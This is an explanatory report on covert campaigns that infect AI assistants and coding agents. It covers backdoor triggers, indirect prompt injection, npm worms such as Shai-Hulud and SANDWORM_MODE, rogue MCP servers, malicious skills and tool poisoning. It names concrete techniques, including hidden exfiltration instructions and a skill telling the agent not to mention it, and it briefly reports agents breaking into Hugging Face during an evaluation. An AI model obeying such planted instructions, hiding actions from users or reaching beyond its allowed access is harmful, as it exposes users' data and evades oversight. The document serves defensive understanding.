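# Covert hacking campaigns that infect AI assistants in many countries at once

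## What it means to infect an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer a user's requests. Many assistants can also read mail, run code, send messages and log in to other services, and these are called agents. Attackers infect an assistant by hiding a malicious rule or program, called an implant, inside it, so that it does what they want while still working normally for its owner. In a covert campaign, they infect many assistants and try to avoid detection. People in most countries install the same popular assistants and add-ons from the same public libraries, and their machines fetch updates from the same servers, so a single implant in shared software can reach victims in many countries without a separate break-in for each one.

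The word "infect" comes from older computer viruses and only partly fits AI assistants. A conventional virus is a program, but the implant in an AI assistant can also be a sentence of ordinary English in a memory file that the language model treats as an instruction.

### One request through an agent

An office worker might ask an agent to find last month's invoices in her mail and enter the totals in a shared spreadsheet. The harness, which is the software around the language model, places standing startup instructions, notes kept in memory from earlier sessions, and descriptions of the available tools before her request, and sends all of this text to the model. The model responds with more text, in this case a call to the mail tool to search for invoices. The harness checks the call against its approval rules, supplies the credential (a password, key or token that opens the mail account),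 runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the text. The model then produces another call, this time to the spreadsheet, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer for the worker.

An attacker can plant a rule at any point on this route. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who poisons the training data or circulates a doctored copy of the model can build a rule into them. Memory can hold a false note from an earlier session. An attacker can rewrite the harness's settings, including the startup instructions and the approval rules. Users also extend the harness with add-ons such as skills and MCP servers, which often come from outside suppliers. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do a task. An MCP server is a service that offers the agent tools through a common standard,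 the Model Context Protocol. All of this runs on ordinary code, which can carry ordinary malware. An attacker can also put a rule in an email, because the model processes whatever text the email contains.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) compares these places by how an implant gets in, how long it lasts and what it takes to remove it.

| Where the rule sits | How it gets there | How long it lasts | What removes it |
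|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Poisoned training data; a doctored copy or modification of a model | Survives the end of a session, and sometimes further training | A known-good copy of the model |
| Memory and document stores | A poisoned note, record or summary | As long as the store exists; shared memory can spread it | Rebuilding the store from records of known origin |
| Harness settings | Altered startup instructions or approval rules | Across sessions and restarts | Signed settings from outside the assistant's reach |
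| Add-ons | A malicious skill, plugin or tool description | Until removal; a common update channel can spread it widely | Uninstalling, rebuilding, and replacing every credential within reach |
| Ordinary code | A malicious package, installer or model loader | As long as any other malware on the machine | The same as for add-ons |
| Content read in passing | A mail, web page, document or tool result | Normally until the session ends | Clearing the session and quarantining the source |

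Different implants can cause the same visible damage. If mail leaks from the worker's account, investigators cannot tell from the leak alone whether the rule was in the weights, the memory or an add-on. Installing a fresh copy of the model does not clean a poisoned memory. Temporary content can also become a lasting infection. A malicious mail normally loses its effect when the session closes, but if the harness saves a summary of that mail to memory, the rule returns in later sessions. Matsuoka describes a two-stage attack that uses this persistence, in which one message plants a dormant rule and a later one activates it. Each message looks less suspicious than a single message that did both.

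An implant does no harm by itself. Matsuoka argues that data can leak only if five conditions hold together: the assistant has access to a secret, something activates the implanted rule, the harness lets the assistant act, a route to the outside is open, and someone at the other end can receive the result. A model on an isolated computer cannot send data anywhere, whatever its weights contain, but the same rule could do serious harm in an agent with mail access and cloud credentials. Tests of a model in a chat window are therefore weak evidence of its safety inside a particular harness.

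### Prompt injection, supply chains, worms and command channels

Prompt injection is the attack most specific to language models. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) defines it as input designed to make a model ignore its original instructions and follow unauthorised ones. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions to the assistant. In the indirect form, which matters more for large campaigns, the attacker hides them in material that somebody else's assistant will read. For example, one of the worker's invoices might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant that processes the page to forward her contact list to an outside address. She can't see the instruction, but the model receives it in the same run of text as the invoice and cannot reliably tell which words came from her.

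McHugh and colleagues, who work for a company that sells defences against such attacks, cite a benchmark in which every model tested was vulnerable to the indirect form, and the more capable models did worse on text tasks. These results predate the models now in use, so the rates may have changed. But the underlying difficulty is part of how agents work, because they receive instructions and data in the same stream.

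In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a supplier's product or update, and customers install the altered version themselves. In October 2026, attackers did this to Tensorlake, a cloud platform where developers run AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The attackers published a malicious release of Tensorlake's software kit on npm, a public registry of reusable JavaScript software. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the kit averages about 12,000 downloads a week, and researchers detected the malicious release about 11 minutes after it was published. The malicious code ran during installation on the developer's own machine, outside Tensorlake's sandboxes.

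That release carried a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next without new action by the attacker. Shai-Hulud spreads using stolen credentials. It searches an infected machine for the tokens that let a developer publish packages, lists the packages that developer controls, and tries to publish infected versions, which other developers then install. A worm among AI assistants can spread through text alone. McHugh and colleagues describe Morris-II, a research demonstration in which a hidden instruction made email assistants copy the instruction into the messages they passed on.

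Attackers who want to control malware after it is installed need a command channel, which they use to send orders to infected systems and receive data from them. Defenders try to find and block the channel's address. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Tensorlake malware could look up this address in a smart contract, a small program on the public Ethereum blockchain. Its operators could therefore move to a new server without publishing a new package, so blocking one server may not end an infection.

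### Whose assistant, and whose instructions

News reports use "AI hacking" for events that have little in common. The events differ in who runs the AI system and who gave it the harmful instruction.

Sometimes the attackers run the AI assistant themselves, as a tool. For example, Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a China-linked group used a framework named ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The article also describes a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. A language model on the attackers' server generated commands, and an implant on the victim's machine executed them. The implant contained no AI, and the victims did not need to have an AI assistant.

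In other cases, an agent given a legitimate task by a legitimate operator breaks into someone else's system while pursuing it. OpenAI's agents did this at the model library Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, though no outside attacker had infected them.

In this report, an infected AI assistant is one that belongs to the victim but receives instructions from an attacker. A clear case is SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign of 19 malicious npm packages whose names imitated popular tools. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes how the malware added a rogue MCP server to the settings of several coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. The attackers could use that server to give the assistant hidden instructions to read sensitive files and send out their contents. The developer had installed the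 assistant for legitimate work and had already given it access to the machine.

One threat report can cover more than one class. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*, a Romanian summary of a Google report on the third quarter of 2026, covers a group that tried to make the Gemini assistant carry out the first stages of a break-in. It also covers TeamPCP, a group that put backdoors into tools used by coding assistants and altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that assistants would recommend malicious ones. The Gemini case is the use of AI as a weapon, while TeamPCP's victims are developers whose own assistants mislead them. The two cases need different defences, because a provider can close an attacker's account with an AI service, but that does not protect a developer with a poisoned tool.

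### What makes a campaign covert

A covert implant leaves the assistant's ordinary behaviour unchanged until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. Matsuoka represents this with a function T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current conversation, e the surroundings (web pages, documents, tool descriptions), m the memory and h the state of the harness. T equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The system follows the attacker's policy when T = 1 and otherwise chooses its actions as a clean system would. The attacker wants the implant to act reliably when T = 1, leave the assistant as useful as normal when T = 0, and rarely activate by accident.

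Because T depends on all four inputs, the trigger can be a date, a pair of ordinary technical terms in one message, or the presence of a particular tool; it doesn't have to be a strange code word. A tester who examines the model alone doesn't vary e, m and h as they vary in a real workplace, and so may never set off the trigger.

Matsuoka gives an invented example. A company runs the same agent on laptops and build servers and for cloud administration. A popular add-on contains a rule to pass on any message that triggers it and then delete every repository and backup within reach. The rule lies dormant for months, until a routine-looking incident email contains the right combination of topics. Agents that can only draft text become carriers, passing the message on without doing damage, while agents with cloud credentials start deleting. The email's sender need not have written the rule.

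The other way to hide an infection is to use trusted channels. An implant that arrives in an official update, or an order that arrives in a normal email, does not look like an intrusion. Attackers used both methods of concealment before AI assistants existed, and the best-documented example is the SolarWinds compromise of 2020.

### SolarWinds, the precedent

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose program Orion lets organisations monitor and manage their networks. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the campaign began in September 2019, and the attackers first put test code into Orion as a dry run. From February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access, into a file that SolarWinds then shipped in its updates. The US government later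 identified the attackers as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), citing the company's chief executive, dates the breach of SolarWinds' network to as early as January 2019.

FireEye, the security firm that discovered the backdoor, explains in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) why it was hard to see. The infected file had SolarWinds' own digital signature, so customers' machines accepted it as genuine. After installation, the backdoor did nothing for 12 to 14 days. It then checked for security tools and stayed inactive while certain ones were running. Its command channel imitated the traffic that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds, and the attackers mostly connected from internet addresses in the victim's own country.

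It also let the attackers choose among their victims. Each infected machine looked up an internet address that contained the name of its network in coded form. The reply could direct the machine to a command server or shut the backdoor down permanently.

Official counts show that the attackers were selective. In January 2021, four US agencies said in the *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (CISA, 2021) that approximately 18,000 Orion customers were affected and that "a much smaller number" suffered further intrusion. Two months later, FBI official Tonya Ugoretz (*Statement of Tonya Ugoretz*, 2021) told the Senate that more than 16,000 customers were affected. She said investigators had so far found follow-on activity on the systems of nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations. On those numbers, the attackers are known to have exploited less than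 1 per cent of the customers they could have reached. Ugoretz warned that the count might change.

Such restraint suits espionage. It also helps keep the campaign secret, because every intrusion gives defenders another chance to notice it. The campaign became known after FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems.

The attackers needed no special effort to reach many countries, because organisations around the world used Orion. FireEye found victims in North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including governments, consultancies and telecommunications firms. Ugoretz cites an earlier attack, NotPetya, that spread internationally even though it started from a product with a mainly national market. Russian government hackers put malicious code into a routine update of Ukrainian accounting software, and the attack crippled shipping companies, pharmaceutical manufacturers and hospitals.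 NotPetya was destructive and soon obvious, but like the SolarWinds attack it got in through a routine software update.

An infected AI assistant can give attackers a route into users' systems, as the SolarWinds backdoor did, but it doesn't need a fixed list of commands. The SolarWinds backdoor accepted 18, such as writing a file or restarting the machine, and FireEye could document every one. An assistant's model can turn an order in plain language into calls to whatever tools the user has connected.

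### Parts of the pattern in real incidents

Real incidents with AI assistants cover parts of this chain, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that covers all of it, from dormant implant to simultaneous damage on a large scale. SANDWORM_MODE comes close in several ways. It arrived through a public registry, spread through its victims' own publishing accounts, and waited 48 to 96 hours before its second stage, which tampered with assistants. Help Net Security notes that the malware skipped this delay on automated build servers. Such machines often exist only for minutes, so they would probably have been gone before the second stage began.

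Other cases show only parts of the attack chain. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a malicious extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that someone published on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The extension collected information about the machine it ran on and tried to open a hidden connection back to the attacker, so the case involved a trusted source and an attempted command channel. *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an incident, investigated by the security firm Mandiant, in which the attacker took over a coding session already in progress, stole tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub, and spread the Shai-Hulud worm to about 100 code repositories.

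## Poisoned software packages and updates

Programmers build most software partly from packages that other people publish in registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Those packages often depend on others. According to *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026), a single business application typically draws in hundreds of npm packages that nobody chose individually. AI assistants depend on the same registries. Developers use packages to build harnesses, add-ons and connections to model providers, and coding agents install packages themselves. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package may therefore be able to run code on every machine that installs it.

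### The loop of a package worm

npm lets a package run a script on the user's machine during installation, before any program has used the package. Package worms usually start there. According to Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, the script downloads Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and uses it to start the hidden main part of the malware. The installation then finishes normally, and most developers notice nothing. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, an analysis for the security firm StepSecurity, explains the choice of Bun. Most security tools in this field monitor Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript, and their method of monitoring does not work in Bun.

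The malware then searches the machine for publishing tokens. The most useful ones work without a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. With such a token, the worm uploads infected new versions of all the developer's packages, and other developers receive these as ordinary updates. Some of them publish packages too, so the cycle repeats without the attacker having to plant another package.

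A worm can often steal more from a build server than from a laptop, because build servers, which test and publish software automatically, hold credentials for publishing and for cloud accounts. On some build servers, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm that Kurmi analysed could exchange the server's temporary identity token for permission to publish each package, so it did not need to find a stored publishing token.

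This kind of worm keeps growing as long as each infected account infects, on average, more than one other before someone removes the poisoned versions. Companies can lower that number by blocking installation scripts, limiting each token to one package, or waiting a few days before accepting new releases. StepSecurity sells a product that enforces the waiting period. Kurmi defends the wait by arguing that researchers identify most malicious packages within hours.

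Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* dates the first Shai-Hulud worm to September 2025 and says it returned in November and December with functions that wipe data. The worm's spreading cycle involves no AI. Two attacks that summer had already involved coding assistants, but neither was a worm.

### Amazon Q and Nx

In July 2025, an official release of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to a code editor, contained an instruction that an attacker had planted to make the assistant carry out destructive actions. The release process let the instruction through to users, but the attacker had made a syntax error that kept it from working.

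A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. Their malware prompted coding agents already installed on victims' machines to search for sensitive files. Ordinary malware has to carry a list of places where secrets are usually stored, but an agent can work from a general description and use a file's name or contents to judge whether it fits. Agents also routinely read files, so their searches are less conspicuous than those of an unknown program. However, a model may refuse the request, and many machines have no agent installed.

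### SANDWORM_MODE

By February 2026, attackers had combined the two techniques in SANDWORM_MODE, which spread as a worm and also tampered with AI assistants. According to an analysis by the security firm Socket, reported by Help Net Security, the packages kept the normal behaviour of the tools they imitated, so a developer who mistyped a name still got something that worked. Within seconds of installation, the malware sent the keys to any cryptocurrency wallets it found to the attackers. Its slower, more visible activity began only in a delayed second stage, so a developer who noticed something odd would have had little reason to suspect a package installed days earlier.

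The second stage searched password managers, notes and stored messages. It planted its rogue MCP server in the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, an assistant for the editor VS Code. It also installed a hook in Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. The hook could download the malware again whenever the developer worked on a project. The second stage first tried to send out the stolen data through a web service, then through private GitHub repositories, and finally by hiding it in lookups of internet addresses.

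The malware collected keys for nine providers of language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and checked that each key had the right format for its provider. Besides stealing these keys, the attackers could use the rogue server to give the assistant hidden instructions. The attack also hid in the assistant's settings, so Socket advised victims to check them for unknown MCP servers as well as delete the packages. Help Net Security gives no figure for how many assistants followed the instructions. Cloudflare, GitHub and npm shut down the servers, accounts and packages soon after Socket alerted them.

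### LiteLLM and the theft of AI service keys

A company that uses several language models often sends its requests through a gateway, a program that offers one connection to many providers. The gateway can reach the keys for all of those providers. In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, along with the security scanner Trivy and projects of the security company Checkmarx.

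Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, also tracked as UNC6780, got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). It then planted a program called SANDCLOCK that extracted Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the machines victims used to build software. The group made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found that attackers used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud accounts.

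Trivy shows why developers' tools appeal to such a group. Many organisations run the scanner automatically on their build servers, where it has access to the secrets that TeamPCP wanted. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Rise of TeamPCP and the Supply Chain Threat Landscape* lists seven distribution channels that the group's operations affected, including npm, PyPI, Docker Hub and two sources of editor extensions. It also states that about 3,800 of GitHub's own internal repositories were reportedly taken.

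Stolen AI keys have at least two uses. The simpler one is anonymous access to a model at the victim's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who already combine many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind shared gateways, which makes it harder for providers to see who is doing what. Google's report does not connect TeamPCP's stolen keys to that activity, but they would be useful for it. The second use is to turn an organisation's own AI systems against it, for example by having an internal assistant find and collect confidential documents. Google presents this as something attackers could do, and is similarly cautious about LiteLLM, saying the incident "could lead to considerable exposure" of keys.

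The attackers here targeted the software and credentials around the assistant. In early 2026, Google's analysts saw attackers use familiar supply-chain methods against the connecting software, but found no sign that they could break the core security of the leading models.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the poisoned build cache

TeamPCP's next campaign was Mini Shai-Hulud. Socket dates its start to 29 April 2026, according to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the first targets were packages related to the business-software company SAP. On 11 May the attackers attacked TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. One of these libraries is downloaded about 12 million times a week, according to the security firm Corgea. Akamai says this was the first wave of Shai-Hulud that did not begin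 with a stolen credential.

TanStack's Tanner Linsley published a review of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it. The attack began with a pull request on GitHub, where anyone can copy a public project and propose a change. Automatic tests on a newcomer's proposal normally wait until a maintainer approves them, but TanStack's separate workflow for measuring the size of the finished software started without approval and ran the proposed code. The workflow's author had tried to limit it to read-only access, but the limit did not cover the build cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time. Official releases used the same cache as outside proposals of this kind.

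The attacker's code wrote altered files into the cache under the label that the release workflow would look up next, and GitHub saved the result at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later the attacker edited the proposal so that it showed no changes, closed it and deleted its branch, but the poisoned cache remained.

Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow as usual. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the attackers' code. The maintainer had done nothing wrong, and the attackers did not need anyone to approve their proposal.

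TanStack released its packages through npm's trusted publishing, a system that avoids stored passwords. GitHub issues a short-lived identity token for the release workflow, and npm accepts it as proof that the package comes from the project. The official publishing step never ran because the project's tests had failed, but the malware read the token from the build machine's memory and used it to send its own packages directly to npm. A second merge produced another batch. Between 19:20 and 19:26 the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

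Linsley traces the attack to the workflow that ran strangers' code, the shared cache, and a token that other programs on the build machine could read. The attack needed all three weaknesses, so fixing any one would have stopped it. These weaknesses were not new, as a researcher had documented cache poisoning in 2024, and the attackers copied their memory-reading script from a March 2025 attack, including the comment that credited its source.

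TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. Linsley considers the failed tests lucky, because an attacker who had not broken them could have published unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack could not withdraw most of the packages itself, because npm does not let publishers remove a package that others depend on. The malicious versions remained available until npm's staff acted.

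### Valid provenance for malicious packages

The malicious TanStack packages passed a check that many security teams recommend, which is to verify a package's provenance attestation. This signed record shows where and how someone built the package, and it is meant to expose packages that an impostor built elsewhere. Kurmi found that the malicious packages had valid attestations at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a widely used standard for such records. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. Kurmi calls this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations.

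The record was accurate, because TanStack's release workflow had produced the packages. An attestation identifies the workflow that built a package but cannot show whether anyone tampered with that workflow. A rule to accept only attested packages would therefore not have protected a coding agent that installs packages unattended. Comparing a package with its previous version would have helped more. In Kurmi's example, the download grew from 190 to 905 kilobytes and contained a large file that was not on the project's own list of contents.

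Trusted publishing still removes a real danger, because it leaves no long-lived password for a worm to steal. But it shifts trust to the link between npm and the project's repository, which can have its own faults. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one that came to light in October. It involved slugs, the short names that identify a project in a web address, and exposed more than 1,500 packages to attack, though that figure does not show how many were attacked.

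### Start-up hooks and the wiper

Once installed, Mini Shai-Hulud used coding assistants mainly as a hiding place. Claude Code's settings file can list programs to run at the start of each session, and VS Code can run a task whenever someone opens a folder. The worm added an entry to both. Kurmi found that each entry started a script in the other tool's folder, so a developer who cleaned only one folder would leave part of the infection behind. Akamai notes that deleting the poisoned package did not remove the entries.

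The start-up entry launches an ordinary program. Unlike in the Nx attack or SANDWORM_MODE, the language model never reads the entry, so it has no chance to refuse. Training a model to resist prompt injection would therefore not stop this attack, and defenders have to protect the settings file instead.

The worm also targeted AI assistants. According to Kurmi, the more than 100 file locations it searched included settings files for Claude and for Kiro, another coding assistant. Some of these files record which MCP servers an assistant uses and can contain the credentials for those servers.

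The attackers made some of their changes on GitHub under the author name "claude" with an invented address. Neither had any connection to Anthropic's model. According to the security firm Flashpoint, they used the name because another change by "claude" attracts little attention in a team that uses Claude Code every day.

The worm also made its own removal dangerous. Akamai describes a background program that keeps using the stolen token and wipes the victim's home directory as soon as someone revokes it. Kurmi connects the wipe to a new npm token that the worm creates in the victim's account, with a description containing a threat to erase the owner's computer, and separately describes a background program that monitors GitHub tokens. It is therefore not entirely clear which token triggers the wipe. Revoking a stolen token is a standard first response to a theft, but in either case victims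 have to disconnect the machine first.

### What the stolen credentials led to

One victim was Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code first ran on the company's build servers at 19:21 on 11 May, about a minute after the first TanStack release. The company noticed the attack and replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but it missed one.

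On 14 May an attacker used that credential, which belonged to an automated account, to make changes on GitHub and began copying the company's code. A ransom demand followed on 15 May. Grafana Labs learned of it the next morning and did not pay. The attacker had copied all of its repositories, including private ones with internal tools and business contacts, but the company found no sign that the attacker had accessed customers' production systems. Mandiant independently checked the records and found no evidence of tampering in the code that Grafana Labs delivers to users.

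The attack on Grafana Labs began with the poisoned packages. The worm needed a few minutes of access, and the extortion came days later through an account that looked legitimate. Even after a company removes all the malware, anyone who holds the credentials may still be able to get in.

AI developers were among the other victims. The security company Phoenix Security lists two employee devices at OpenAI and one developer's device at Mistral AI, and a $25,000 extortion demand in the Mistral case. Flashpoint reports that TeamPCP offered Mistral's code for sale, claiming to have about 5 gigabytes from 450 internal repositories. Kurmi's list of infected software also includes Mistral's public packages for connecting programs to its models, so the worm could have infected customers who were building their own assistants.

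### How many packages

Published counts for Mini Shai-Hulud range from 42 packages to more than 300. They differ mostly because some are counts of packages and others are counts of versions, and because they cover different waves of the attack.

TanStack's figures cover only its own family of packages. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) give the same figures, and the 84 "artifacts" Socket counted are the same 84 versions. Other lists add packages the worm infected elsewhere, such as at the automation company UiPath. These include lists by Corgea and the blogger karmine05, Snyk's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Compromise May 2026*, and an analysis by the security firm NCC Group, which Salivio's *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns* (2026) summarises.

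| What the count covers | Packages | Malicious versions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack only, 11 May | 42 | 84 | GitLab |
| TanStack and others | 169 on npm, plus several on PyPI | 373 | Corgea |
| TanStack and others | 172 entries | Not given | Snyk |
| TanStack and others | More than 170 on npm, 2 on PyPI | About 404 | Salivio |
| TanStack and others | 42 + 133 = 175 | 84 + 322 = 406 | karmine05 |
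| AntV packages, later in May | 323 | 637 | Flashpoint |

The four lists that cover TanStack and others differ by only a few packages, probably because researchers compiled them at different times. The security firm Aikido warned that its list was still changing. Kurmi's list includes version 3.6.2 of a package from the OpenSearch project but omits version 3.8.0, which Kurmi used in a test of the live malware.

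The AntV wave was a separate event. The attackers took over one npm account with publishing rights to much of AntV, a collection of tools for displaying data, and published all 637 versions in 22 minutes. NCC Group's total is too small to include this wave. If no package appears in both waves, NCC Group's and Flashpoint's figures add up to roughly 495 packages and 1,040 versions. TecnoAndroid's *Worm npm testmetest* gives a figure of 314 packages, which is close to the AntV count and probably refers to that wave alone.

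NCC Group's figure of more than 518 million weekly downloads measures how popular the affected packages normally are, not how many victims there were. The other numbers don't count victims either. When TanStack published its review, it did not yet know how many people had downloaded the malicious versions.

### From ChainDrop to the present

The worm's source code became public on 12 May, and similar attacks continued through the summer and autumn. In July, the security firm CrowdStrike found an npm worm that could destroy files on developers' systems. The Russian news report *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) compares the worm's activity to the ordinary work of an AI agent. The comparison is plausible because coding agents also install packages, run scripts and read settings files in quick succession. Where many people use agents, the agents' normal activity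 makes malware harder to notice, even if the malware never interacts with them.

TeamPCP is not the only group linked to such attacks. Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). The company also warns that attackers have begun to probe AI-based coding systems.

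ChainDrop followed in August and infected 444 npm packages. Heaton, a consultant summarising a report in The Register, says that they included basic components such as keyv and flat-cache, which, together with similar packages, are downloaded around two billion times a month. Few developers choose these components or know that they use them. ChainDrop could also start when a developer opened an infected project in VS Code, so being careful about what one installs does not protect against it. The start-up mechanism Heaton describes is part of the editor, so ChainDrop did not need an AI assistant on the machine.

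The attack on Tensorlake, outlined in the previous section, came in October. Mishcon de Reya adds that the malware looked for the configuration files of several AI development tools, so assistants were again a target. It also contained a "hostage token" mechanism that, under certain conditions, could wipe the victim's home directory when the owner revoked a stolen GitHub token. Socket saw similarities to ChainDrop. Researchers caught the release quickly, but the Grafana case shows how quickly a worm can act once a build server installs it.

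The attackers behind testmetest, a worm that researchers found later the same month, used assistants more systematically, both to hide the malware and to start new infections. According to TecnoAndroid's report on research by the security firm JFrog, infected repositories contained start-up entries and settings for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. A developer who downloaded a colleague's infected repository and opened it in one of these tools could start the malware without installing any package.

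The attackers hid the main program in files of about 13 megabytes, which GitHub's code search did not index. Another firm, SafeDep, had first concluded that only the attackers' own accounts contained the worm. JFrog's first search found 26 repositories in which the important files looked almost empty. After its researchers examined the stored data directly, they counted 42 infected repositories with 11 legitimate owners and found activity going back to July. The campaign used only 25 npm package names, and some of those packages were harmless decoys.

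On 29 October, attackers bypassed the package registries and poisoned the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace. The malicious versions stayed available for about 11 hours, and Thoughtworks estimates that they may have affected up to 5,000 users. The Amazon Q attack fifteen months earlier also targeted the software that connects a coding assistant to its editor, but this time the malicious code ran.

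## Malicious add-ons, tool servers and instruction files

The poisoned extension on Cursor's marketplace contained malicious code, but an add-on for an agent can be harmful without any. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose instructions told the agent to send the attacker hidden copies of the user's messages and not to mention it. The skill needed no program because the user had already given the agent access to the mail account. A person reading the file would notice that the instructions were malicious, but an agent may follow them. Antivirus software has little to detect, since the agent uses its normal mail tool and a valid credential.

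Hostile text can reach the model through a skill, an MCP server's tool descriptions, or a file in a project folder. Fake AI browser extensions deceive the user rather than the model.

### Skills from public marketplaces

When a task calls for a skill, the harness adds the skill's instructions to the text it sends to the model. Any scripts in the skill run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025. Within three months, community registries listed more than 98,000 of them, typically without a security review.

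In early 2026, a campaign named ClawHavoc spread malware through ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Koi checked 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them from this campaign. The campaign's skills were disguised as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube video summariser. Their documentation required users to install another program first, and that program was malware. According to Koi, Mac users received Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which copies passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users received a program that records keystrokes, packed in a password-protected archive that automatic scanners could not open.

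Because the malware was stored elsewhere, the skill's own files could look clean. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 (86.3 per cent) used this fake-prerequisite method. The study attributes the lack of variety to a few large campaigns and describes most of these attacks as familiar package attacks in a new setting.

Six of the skills Koi found worked differently. Two hid a backdoor deep inside working code that ran only when someone used the skill, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out the contents of a settings file where OpenClaw keeps its secrets. Ordinary password-stealing malware can also take such files. Gazeta.Ru describes a theft, investigated by the security firm Hudson Rock, in which this kind of malware copied an OpenClaw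 assistant's working files during a general search for sensitive data. The files included a token that could let the thief connect to the assistant from outside.

Liu and colleagues found two main strategies among the 157 malicious skills they confirmed. In 110 of them, the skill fetched and ran outside code but did not try to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 tried to override the instructions without fetching and running outside code, and only eight did both. One skill that manipulated the agent barred it from using its tool for asking the user questions. A scanner that looks only for suspicious downloads would miss skills that only manipulate the agent, and one that looks only for manipulative language would miss many of the skills that steal data.

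Many attackers copy a skill that people already trust. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a skill for making presentations, with three added lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. A later campaign, TrojanPony, did the same on a larger scale. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* reports that the attackers copied well-known skills, added words such as "improved" to their names, and left most functions working while the skill installed a password stealer on Windows. The security firm AIR counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November, a total that includes infected AI apps and a fake version of a video game as well as skills.

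Agents can also find malicious add-ons without a user's help. The Hacker News (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. In tests by the security firm Island, Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT suggested repositories from the campaign without being given a link. An agent with permission to install software could go on to install a repository it had suggested. The attackers also faked the usual signs of a good reputation. Island found a copy of a popular skill collection with 63 stars, GitHub's version of likes, and an account whose name differed from a real developer's by one character.

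### Tool descriptions on MCP servers

The model chooses between the tools on an MCP server by their descriptions. In an attack called tool poisoning, someone adds instructions to a description. For example, a currency converter's description might include an instruction to read a private file and include its contents in every request to the converter. The user may see only the tool's name. The model receives the description even in a session where it never needs the converter, so it can still follow the instruction.

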